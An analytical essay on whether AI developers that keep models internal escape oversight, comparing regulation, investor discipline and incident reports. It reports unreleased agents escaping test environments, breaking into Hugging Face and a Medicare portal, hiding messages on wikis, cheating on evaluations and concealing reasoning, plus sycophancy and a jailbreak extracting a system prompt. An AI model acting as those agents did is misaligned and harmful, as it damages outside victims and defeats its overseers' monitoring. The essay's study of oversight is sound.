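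OpenAI was under financial pressure when it cancelled the Astra upgrade. Its operating loss for the second quarter had widened to $12.3 billion, and Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue, with $11.6 billion to OpenAI's $6.7 billion, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. The article also describes a price war between the two companies. The cancellation came one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, a bad time to be missing a flagship.

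A company can depend heavily on customers and still hold a model back, and commercial pressure doesn't lead every company to the same decision. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused some of its work over safety, while Anthropic insisted that its own measures were good enough to carry on. Both companies, it noted, were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

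It is less clear how much OpenAI gave up, since it cancelled one version but kept selling its best models. The day after the cancellation, it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-range model at a fifth of the flagship's price. By 19 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra; *AI #195*, by the AI commentator Zvi, lists it among that week's new models. Customers who had expected the upgrade in October so waited seven weeks at most.

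OpenAI's safety and commercial motives for cancelling the launch are also hard to separate, because a business will not give its files to an agent that misreports what it did with them. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar when it releases a model to users, which suggests that having customers raised the standard, contrary to what the critics claim. But OpenAI had spent the summer explaining break-ins to officials and the press, and it might have cancelled the launch because of them rather than its customers.

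The episode also cannot show what OpenAI would have done without customers. It might have spent longer on the model, but it might also have put the model to work for its own engineers under a standard that no user had tested. The company planned to keep refining the underlying model in any case.

### What keeping a model inside does prevent

Anthropic warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Its spokesperson explained to Mills that the company's responsibility "starts in training and covers how we use models ourselves". Anthropic sells models, so it would naturally take this view, but the record of the past year supports it.

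Withholding a model does reduce misuse by outsiders. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can find and exploit previously unknown security flaws. According to Fortune (2026), it was the first model OpenAI planned to release that met the company's own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Some of its many users will be criminals, and OpenAI had to build stronger protections against cyber abuse before the launch. If the company had kept the model internal, those criminals could not have sent it requests.

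People without access as customers might still have stolen the model. A thief who copied the weights could use it without any company monitoring him. Employees can also misuse a model, often under fewer restrictions than the public. Because of this risk, Anthropic recommends that developers of the most capable systems put controls on all their staff, "up to and including the company's CEO".

Accidents in training and internal use can happen without customers, as an unreleased model's part in the Hugging Face break-in showed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. OpenAI also requires an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend, before staff may use models like Astra. These measures would work just as well in a company with no customers, if it kept them up.

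The invented example from earlier gives a rough idea of when withholding a model is worth it. Customers would lose $100 million of benefit and avoid $1 million of harm, a net loss of $99 million. Withholding therefore does more good than harm if buyers' misuse causes more than $99 million, about a tenth, of the $1 billion in harm that outsiders bear. This assumes the company doesn't become more careless with a model that only its staff will see. If misuse causes $700 million of the harm, withholding is clearly better, but outsiders still bear the other $300 million and have no product to boycott.

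## The case for regulating the developer instead of the release

In the invented example, outsiders still faced $300 million of expected harm after the developer stopped selling its model. A law whose safety duties begin only when a model is released would do nothing about that harm. People who hold the third view think release was always the wrong trigger. They would place duties on the company itself from the time it starts building powerful models, whether or not it ever sells one. If they are right, oversight can survive the loss of customers, and it matters much less whether customers were a good check.

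### Dangerous before anyone can buy it

The basic argument appears in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a short January 2025 essay by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR often runs these tests shortly before launch, and it wrote that past efforts, including its own, had focused on that moment. Car makers run crash tests before sale because a bad car mainly endangers its buyer, but METR argues that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company.

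Someone could steal a model's weights, or the research secrets needed to build another model, and a test before launch does nothing to prevent that. METR says that training is also harder to undo than deployment. A company can close a public API or tell its staff to stop using a model, but it has to guard the weights for as long as it keeps them, because they are still worth stealing.

Employees might also misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons. Testing the model after staff have started using it is too late to prevent this. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* (2026) gives the example of an insider who gets a well-behaved model to hand its own weights to a foreign government.

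The model itself might pursue goals that nobody gave it. METR imagines AI agents that sabotage research, copy themselves to outside computers, or persuade and coerce people into helping them, possibly while still in training. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a milder case. According to Transformer, OpenAI had told an unreleased model to keep some test results private, but the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The Hugging Face break-in became public a day later. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared it to an aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't passengers.

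METR thinks secrecy makes all of these dangers worse, because the public can't prepare for a risk it doesn't know about. For instance, if people know that a company has an image generator that can fake any photograph, they can be more suspicious of photographs.

The incidents of 2026 support METR's concern about misbehaving models, but they provide little evidence of how likely theft or misuse by staff is. METR wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, guard the weights, monitor what staff and AI agents do, and protect whistleblowers. It also wanted tests before launch. But all of this was advice about companies' own policies, which they can rewrite, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

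### Uses behind closed doors

By autumn 2026, the argument had moved from company policy to law. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), an October brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, a New York law and policy institute, argued that safeguards must cover "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors" as well as public releases.

Two days later, MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, applied Toh's point to the summer's incidents. They blame the way OpenAI ran its experiment. The models in the Hugging Face case were supposed to solve cybersecurity problems, but they looked for the answers online and then for clues to how OpenAI was grading them. That would have been harmless in a secure test environment. OpenAI's controls were too weak for agents that were trying to escape, and nobody was watching while the agents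 had all the time and computing power they needed.

MacCarthy and Beier doubt that any test environment would be certain to contain a sufficiently powerful model. They also doubt that companies will slow down on their own, since a company that did might permanently lose to its rivals. They therefore want policymakers to oversee the writing of research protocols for AI development, and their reasons apply whether or not a company sells anything.

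The Hugging Face case also shows how a release trigger can fail even when a company sells its model. According to Transformer, one of the models involved was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its guardrails. A developer could meet every legal requirement before releasing the guarded version and still use the unguarded one internally. Unguarded internal use may be common. Gioino (2026) reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows who have written with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, say "internal safeguards have not been deployed" in many cases.

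### What a company would owe, and why the company

The main statement of developer-based regulation predates these incidents. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes that a law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration, and lawmakers could count spending on computing power alone.

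Because the trigger is spending, a self-financing developer couldn't avoid regulation by giving up its customers. Some US state laws, by contrast, depend partly on revenue, which a company that sells nothing may not have. Safe Superintelligence, which has a reported $8 billion in funding and no products on sale, could easily meet the spending threshold. Most new laboratories wouldn't, since the 29 that The Economist counted raised an average of about $400 million each per year.

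Ball and Ramakrishnan don't say how strict a covered company's obligations should be, partly because they may disagree with each other about it. At a minimum, the company might have to report regularly on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the models it was "training, storing, or deploying", and on how it had tested for them. The reports would cover even models unknown outside the company. It might also have to report major decisions as it made them. A stricter law could require a plan for managing risk, a chief risk officer who answers to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest version they mention would resemble nuclear regulation.

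Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer regulating developers to regulating models because it is hard to say which models the rules should cover. Lawmakers have mostly relied on the computing power used in training. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. That September, OpenAI released o1, which gives better answers if it works longer on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

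Counting the operations is difficult too. If a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, it is unclear whether the repeated work counts twice. If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and the company uses that design to train a successor with less computing power than the threshold, lawmakers would have to decide whether the successor is also covered. Such cases might come up all the time at a company that used its best model for research. A law could instead apply to models that behave dangerously, but then developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous behaviour.

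Some dangers come from the developer rather than from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a research secret, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. In another of the paper's examples, a company privately uses a powerful model to make money on the financial markets, and the danger depends partly on the company's other models, strategies and employees. A self-financing developer could closely resemble that company.

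Regular reports also avoid the question of when a model is new, because they fall due whether or not there is a launch.

A law that covers companies can still fail to cover internal models if its individual duties apply only to released ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers publish a document on how their models should behave, but only for models available to the public. A developer that released nothing would be subject to the law but would not have to publish this document.

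A company might also split its research among subsidiaries so that none spent $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with only five to ten American firms at the frontier, the trick would be obvious. If small companies could build cheap models that helped people make biological weapons, a spending threshold would miss them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan don't have a very good answer to this. This gap matters less for a self-financing developer at the frontier, unless better algorithms make frontier research cheap.

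### An inspector with a desk at the plant

Anyone who wants to run a nuclear reactor in the United States needs a licence, whether or not they sell electricity. University research reactors, for example, need one. This makes nuclear power a better comparison than most industries for an AI developer without customers.

The US government first stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants in 1974 as a trial, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania sped up the programme, and by 1981 every operating plant had resident inspectors. Each plant now has at least two from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They visit control rooms, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees about safety worries. They also check whether the faults in the plant's own records have been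 fixed.

A nuclear plant must give Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors an office. The suggested size is 250 square feet, according to the rule as printed by FindLaw. Once the inspectors have passed the security checks, the plant must give them the same "immediate unfettered access" as regular employees. The NRC also publishes its inspection procedures and assessment data online.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine a plant's operator, or suspend or revoke its licence. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. Customers could not have learned this from the electricity they received, which is the same even when a reactor is badly run.

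In the CNN report *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, Nilsen (2026) quotes an NRC employee who said, "We have found stuff the plants did not find". Inspectors can do this partly because they know what to look for. They can compare a valve test with written limits, and the average American nuclear plant is about 42 years old, so they have seen most of its faults before. AI development has no such agreed limits. An inspector could work on site at an AI company, read every log of a model working on its successor, and still not know whether what she read was dangerous. The company would also have no operating licence that she could threaten to take away.

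### Permission to test a drug

An American drug company needs permission long before it has anything to sell. Once it has tested a compound on animals, it sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), along with details of how it makes the drug and a plan for testing it on people. It then waits 30 days, during which the FDA can block the trial with an order called a clinical hold. The FDA can also use a hold to stop the trial later. Trials usually begin with a few dozen volunteers and grow to hundreds or thousands. The company must report unexpected serious side effects within 15 days, or within 7 if fatal or life-threatening. It needs a separate approval to market the drug.

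FDA inspectors can visit hospitals and compare a drug company's data with patients' records, but the agency gets most of its information from documents the company sends it. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) mentions drug trials as a case where society doesn't leave companies to judge their own risks, and argues that AI has no equivalent safeguard.

AI development also lacks two things that make drug trials workable. A trial exposes a limited number of people who have agreed to take part, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to OpenAI's test. The compound also stays the same from one trial to the next, while developers keep retraining their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that drug law can concentrate on the product because what a drugmaker does after a drug leaves the factory does not usually make that drug more dangerous. Much of banking law covers the firm,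 they add, because a bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight.

Much of the FDA's power comes from drug companies' wish to sell their drugs. An AI developer that never meant to release its model could ignore a regulator that could only refuse a launch, but not one whose permission it needed to begin testing. For AI, the closest equivalent to permission to begin testing would be permission to start using a new model inside the company.

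### Cost, secrets and the competence of the state

Reports and audits would cost little compared with a billion-dollar research budget, but waiting for permission could slow a company down considerably. If permission for internal use took 30 days, as it does for a drug trial, and a company retrained its model every week, its engineers would always be a month behind. Regular reports avoid most of this delay, but officials may then learn of a danger only after staff have started using the model. A rule for every American developer would reduce the fear of losing to a domestic rival that MacCarthy and Beier describe, though it wouldn't slow down developers in China.

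Others object to giving the state so much control. In April 2026, Ball argued against a licensing regime like the FDA's in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He thinks no single body could deal with all the risks of such a general technology, and licensing would concentrate too much power and invite political pressure. Ball now works at OpenAI, which has an interest in the matter, but his paper with Ramakrishnan had already left the choice of duties open. A duty to report intrudes much less than a licence, but it leaves officials more dependent on what the company tells them.

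Disclosure could help people steal AI models. METR accepts that transparency sometimes conflicts with security, and that keeping a model secret gives it some protection. It would have developers publish how they make decisions about risk without sharing everything about their models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan would let developers send some reports only to the government. Inspections are harder to reconcile with secrecy, because each inspector is another person a spy could bribe or hack. Nuclear plants take the same risk with their inspectors, but an AI model is easier to steal than a reactor because it can be copied onto a disk.

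Regulators can also grow too close to the companies they watch. Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the NRC, gave Nilsen the example of the Fukushima meltdown in Japan, which followed years of collusion between the government and the plant's operator. The operator's self-inspections had missed safety problems. To keep its resident inspectors objective, the NRC has them inspect other sites too.

That doesn't protect an agency from pressure by its own government. In March 2026, according to Nilsen, NRC officials were proposing to cut yearly inspection hours by 40 per cent to meet the Trump administration's goals, though they would spare the resident inspectors. In September the agency proposed a wider overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules to make them more flexible (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). A proposal discussed in Lawfare would instead set up an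 industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. A government agency and the courts would oversee that body and correct it if the industry captured it, but the agency would have to withstand the same political pressure as the NRC.

The best-supported objection is that regulators would lack the capacity to do the job. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* (June 2026), Ball wrote that the US government had in effect begun to require approval for new models, although nobody, including the officials, knew what the requirements were. The government had hired someone with experience at OpenAI and Anthropic to run its AI testing centre, and fired him within days. Hatheway notes that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Computing power is also scarce outside the companies. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *A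 Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), fears that only people with access to it can do the research needed to hold laboratories to account.

One reply is to ask less of the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an approach in which developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the claims. Officials don't have to invent the standards, but they still need people who can tell a sound claim from a weak one. Such people exist outside the companies. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigated the Hugging Face break-in after OpenAI gave them access.

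### Four facts in dispute

People who disagree about whether customers matter are partly disagreeing about facts, and the answers to four questions would change the strength of each view:

1. **What do users reveal?** If users and other outsiders rarely find dangers that the developer missed, a developer that keeps its models internal deprives the public of little.
2. **What can investors enforce?** A developer might give up its customers and still answer to shareholders or lenders, but perhaps only while it needs their money.
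3. **What does current law reach?** If most duties begin at release, developer-based regulation is largely a proposal, and a company that stopped releasing models today would escape them.
4. **What could inspectors learn?** If people with full access still couldn't recognise a dangerous model, duties on the company would produce reports without much safety.

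## Whether users and outsiders find dangers that insiders miss

In the best-known case of users catching a fault in a frontier model, users had also helped cause the fault. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that caused the model to flatter people. Five days later the company had gone back to the previous version.

### The flattering update

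OpenAI makes updates like this partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, and the company scores them on measures such as whether they are correct, safe and well liked. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, as OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery ("sycophancy").

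The new model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it also supported delusions.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard test sets mostly gave good results, but none of them measured flattery. Yet the company's own statement of how its models should behave has an entire section against flattery, as former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025). The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of ordinary users, whose ratings suggested that they liked it. The only warning came from some of the staff who chat with each new model before launch, who said that the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' ratings instead.

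The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It then added a test for flattery to its launch process and promised to let behavioural problems, such as deception, block a launch even if trial users seem happy.

Some users liked the update and others complained about it, even though both groups came from the same public. This may be partly because OpenAI collected different kinds of feedback from them. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage during the trial, while people explained what was wrong after the launch. A single flattering answer is also pleasant to receive, and the pattern of flattery is easier to see once many people compare their conversations.

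A developer without users would have had no thumbs-up score to train on, so this fault might never have arisen. But employees can also like being agreed with, and a company that trained its internal model on their ratings could end up with a research assistant that praises every proposal. A developer without users would also learn less about how its model affects people outside the company. OpenAI said that by 2025 people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been one of its main concerns.

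### Hugging Face noticed first

The incidents of 2026 mostly involve models that customers could not use, or versions without the usual safeguards. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. Between the 11th and 13th, agents in these tests got into Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of this activity.

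Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself, using an AI system that sorts security alerts. The company reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but did not know whose model was behind the attack.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether any OpenAI data had been affected. On 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in the company's own research systems, which at first seemed unrelated. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that OpenAI's agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

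Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the break-in within days, while OpenAI, which was running the agents, took until 20 July to connect them with it. OpenAI might have made the connection even without Hugging Face's announcement, since the stolen credentials were in the files. But, as one would expect of a company protecting itself, OpenAI's alert went off because of what the agents did to its own systems, not because of the damage to Hugging Face.

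OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs of trouble. By 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in, an internal team had noticed that models in testing had found a way onto the internet, as Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. The agents also sent so many messages through an internal software service that it went down. Security staff investigated and locked the service down without realising the scale of the problem, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. One reason may be that OpenAI tested models on a separate system that nobody monitored by default, a claim by the journalist Harry Booth that the commentator Zvi quotes in *More On An Internal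 OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*.

In both the GPT-4o case and this one, some insiders noticed something before outsiders did, but outsiders made the problem impossible to ignore. The need to respond therefore matters at least as much as the ability to find faults. Hindsight exaggerates this pattern somewhat, because a large company presumably receives many vague warnings that come to nothing, and nobody goes back to count them.

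### A breach that neither side noticed

On 19 June, three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It got past the access controls of a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public files. The portal held aggregate figures, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

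Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, has a 24-hour security centre. Government systems still failed to detect an OpenAI agent's breach of the Medicare portal, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI also missed the breach at the time. It found the breach later, in a review of past agent activity that it had begun partly because of Hugging Face, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*.

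Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the rest from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but the company didn't tell the government until 10 September. It emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Albanese told Altman of his "extreme concern" and set up a task force.

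Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest tests took place in April, at least three months before the public heard of them. ITPro reports that the Hugging Face case prompted this disclosure and another from Meta.

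For the three OpenAI cases, the delays can be counted from the day each problem began:

| | First to raise the alarm | Until OpenAI recognised the problem | Until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o flattery** | Users, after some testers' doubts | 3 days | At once, from users themselves |
| **Hugging Face** | Hugging Face's security staff | 9 days | 5 days for the break-in, 10 for OpenAI's part in it |
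| **Medicare** | OpenAI, in a later review | Up to 54 days | 97 days |

Much of what the public learned about the summer's other breaches seems to go back to Hugging Face's security staff. Their discovery led OpenAI to search its records, where it found the Medicare breach. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity* reports that OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations about its models' activity by 25 September. Hugging Face is unusually well equipped to spot an AI intruder. If the agents had broken only into organisations like Services Australia, OpenAI might have started looking much later.

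None of these outsiders was acting as OpenAI's customer. A company that sold nothing could have broken into the same systems, and Hugging Face would have been just as likely to notice. This weakens the claim that oversight depends on selling, at least for accidents of this kind. It also complicates Kwon and Casper's comparison, because in July an internal model caused damage that outsiders could observe.

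### What insiders can catch when they look

In August, OpenAI extended its monitoring of models from high-risk internal uses and its main training runs to much more of the activity in which they use tools. Classifiers check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The staff responsible are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports an estimate that monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

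OpenAI tested the new system on the recorded activity from July. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That result is encouraging, but OpenAI knew what had gone wrong when it built the system. The September escape that led OpenAI to pause training was a better test, because the model got out through a network fault that the company hadn't known to look for. The system flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

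No customer could have caught a model in training that quickly. The September case is good evidence for the sceptical view that a company can watch its own models better than its users can. But OpenAI built most of this monitoring after an outside company exposed the July break-in. A self-financing developer could easily afford the extra 20 per cent, but it would have less reason to start paying it if nobody outside knew of a problem, or to keep paying it after a few years without incident.

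### If nothing had left the company's systems

Some of the summer's most worrying behaviour happened entirely inside OpenAI. On 19 July, agents took administrative control of part of its research infrastructure. Agents had earlier planted a corrupted file in an internal store of test software, though OpenAI found no evidence that any other process had used it. OpenAI described both incidents in its August report on Hugging Face, which it would presumably not have written if Hugging Face had been untouched. In the same report, it told the public about the warning signs that staff had seen three months earlier, in May.

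Developers do sometimes volunteer such information, as OpenAI did on 20 July when it described the model that had posted private test results on GitHub. In Zvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Jack Clark of Anthropic, a rival developer, praises the company for this and adds that "there are many counter-incentives to publishing stuff like this". He seems right on both points, and his surprise at seeing such a post suggests that they are rare.

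Even when a model has affected outsiders, the developer largely decides what the public hears. OpenAI chose which kinds of incident were serious enough to notify people about, and it generally withholds the names of those affected unless they come forward. The New York Times and the Wall Street Journal reported that those affected included the US departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Some of the activity would have been hard for victims to trace. In one example, agents used public wiki pages as message boards. The wiki's administrators would see odd messages to clean up but have no obvious way to tell that an AI laboratory had caused them.

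If every agent had stayed inside the company, there would have been no victim to notice a problem and nobody for the company to notify. Staff might have found and fixed the same faults, but outsiders could not have distinguished a laboratory that had no incidents from one that did not disclose them.

### What outside testers need

Independent testing can reveal more than customers' complaints, but how much more depends on the tester's access. A ChatGPT account is sometimes enough. During the GPT-4o episode, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its standing instructions. He compared them with the instructions after the rollback to see which changes might have caused the flattery. He didn't need anyone's permission, and he could do this while the episode was still news.

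Hugging Face found ordinary access to commercial models too limited. Its staff wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, so they submitted the attack data to leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. Hugging Face estimated that the analysis would have taken days instead of hours if outsiders had no usable model. When developers keep their models internal, defenders also lose access to tools as strong as the attacker's.

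Specialist testers look for faults that few customers would think to look for. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat on 12.6 per cent of its tests and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 7.8 per cent, according to Zvi. In at least half of Sol's attempts, the model had noticed the rule it was breaking. Earlier OpenAI models behaved similarly, and most often cheated by attacking a system other than the intended target. This resembles what happened at Hugging Face, but the institute found it by testing models directly, without waiting for an accident. It found some cheating in every developer's models, which a tester with access to only one company could not have known.

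Outside testing does not strictly require a launch. A government institute can test a model before release if the developer agrees, just as METR and Redwood Research could investigate the July incident with OpenAI's consent. But a developer that never released anything could turn away a critical tester or offer a weaker version of the model.

### Which faults mass use brings out

These cases cannot show how often users, victims or staff catch dangerous faults, because they include only faults that somebody caught. Nobody has counted the faults that everyone missed. A hypothetical example can at least show what that frequency depends on.

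Suppose customers give a model 100 million tasks a day, and a certain fault occurs once in a million tasks, or 100 times a day. If one in a hundred affected customers notices the fault, and one in ten of those reports it, the developer receives a report every ten days. Now suppose employees give the same model only 100,000 tasks a day. The fault occurs once every ten days, and a monitoring system that checks every log and detects 90% of cases would catch one about every 11 days. Customers used the model a thousand times as much, but the developer learned of the fault at almost the same rate because they reported only one in a thousand cases.

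Flattery is much easier for customers to find. If it affected one task in ten and customers noticed and reported it at the same rates, they would file 10,000 reports a day. No team of testers can match that for a fault that is common, visible in the conversation and unpleasant for the user. Mass use is also good at revealing faults that depend on who the user is, such as bad advice to someone in a crisis whom no tester had imagined.

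Customer reporting works less well for a fault that depends on how the company runs the model. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI found its models' tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's consumer software and instructions. Such safeguards protect customers but also keep them from seeing how the model behaves elsewhere. If the rare fault in the example became a hundred times rarer for customers, they would report it about once every 1,000 days, while staff using the model without those safeguards would still encounter it every ten days.

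Faults that a model conceals are harder for everyone to find. If a model hides a fault and no user notices, even 100 million tasks a day produce no reports of it. A monitor inside the company has more evidence, since it can examine the model's internal activity as well as its answers. But the figure of nine in ten would be optimistic for the unreleased models that reportedly hide their reasoning from the people watching them.

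## Whether investors restrain a company that can pay its own way

Before investing, investors can insist on seeing a company's accounts, contracts and plans, which subscribers can't do, and they can refuse to invest if they dislike what they find. They don't see users' conversations with a model or the logs that the company's monitors read.

Economists who study market discipline distinguish between monitoring and influence. Investors monitor a company by finding out how risky it is and paying more or less for its shares or debt accordingly. They influence it by getting its managers to behave differently. Monitoring can happen without influence, since shareholders who know a company is reckless may sell to people who mind less.

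Investors should have the most influence when a company needs new money, as the economist Michael Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986). Free cash flow is what remains after a company has paid for every project likely to earn more than the cost of its capital. Shareholders would like to receive this money, but managers often prefer to keep it, because it lets the company grow and they don't have to answer outside investors' questions to raise more. Jensen's main example was the oil industry. After prices rose tenfold in the 1970s, oil companies spent heavily on exploration that earned less than it cost and bought businesses they knew little about, including a department store chain. Jensen thought debt could help, because managers who must pay interest can't hoard the cash.

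He was worried about waste, and shareholders might also think it wasteful for a laboratory to spend spare cash on a long safety investigation. If he is right, managers who don't need outside funding will do as they like, which could be better or worse for everyone else.

### What happened at banks

Economists have tested market discipline most thoroughly on banks. Mark Flannery and Sorin Sorescu (1996) studied the interest that American banks paid between 1983 and 1991 on subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays after its other debts. As long as lenders expected the government to protect them, risky banks paid little more than safe ones. Once the government let such lenders take losses, riskier banks had to pay higher rates, which suggests that investors monitor a company when they could lose money.

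Robert Bliss and Flannery then tested whether investors influence managers, in *Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies* (2002). They examined what managers of large American banking groups with publicly traded shares and bonds did after an unusual change in the price of either. If a group's bonds had fallen, for instance, managers responding to bondholders might borrow less or move into safer assets. Some of the managers' actions went in the expected direction, but Bliss and Flannery found no strong evidence that investors regularly influenced them.

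Their design could miss cases where a manager avoids a gamble because she knows bondholders would object, since there would be no price fall to study. Adam Ashcraft (2008) did find signs of influence in troubled banks, which were more likely to recover if they had raised more of their capital as subordinated debt. Still, the research gives much better grounds for expecting investors to notice a risk than for expecting managers to change course. Banks are also an easier case than AI developers, because a bad loan eventually shows up in the accounts, while a model's tendency to deceive its overseers may never do so.

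### What Anthropic disclosed in order to sell shares

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Buyers can sue if the statement misstates an important fact or omits a required one. Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, after submitting a confidential draft in June. The filing has 335 pages, 93 of them on risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

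Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. It spent $8.9 billion on computing. Less than a third of that went to serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Roughly two thirds went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Serving customers therefore already accounts for a minority of Anthropic's computing, although customers still provide nearly all of its income.

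Anthropic had also promised to buy far more computing power than outsiders knew. The October filing left the total blank, so Tom's Hardware added up the individual deals and got between $782 billion and $807 billion. A week later, an amended filing put the total at $895.4 billion, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. By then, some investors had cut their valuation of the company from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after hearing financial details at a private event. They were monitoring the company, as the bank research would predict, but the information they had been given was financial.

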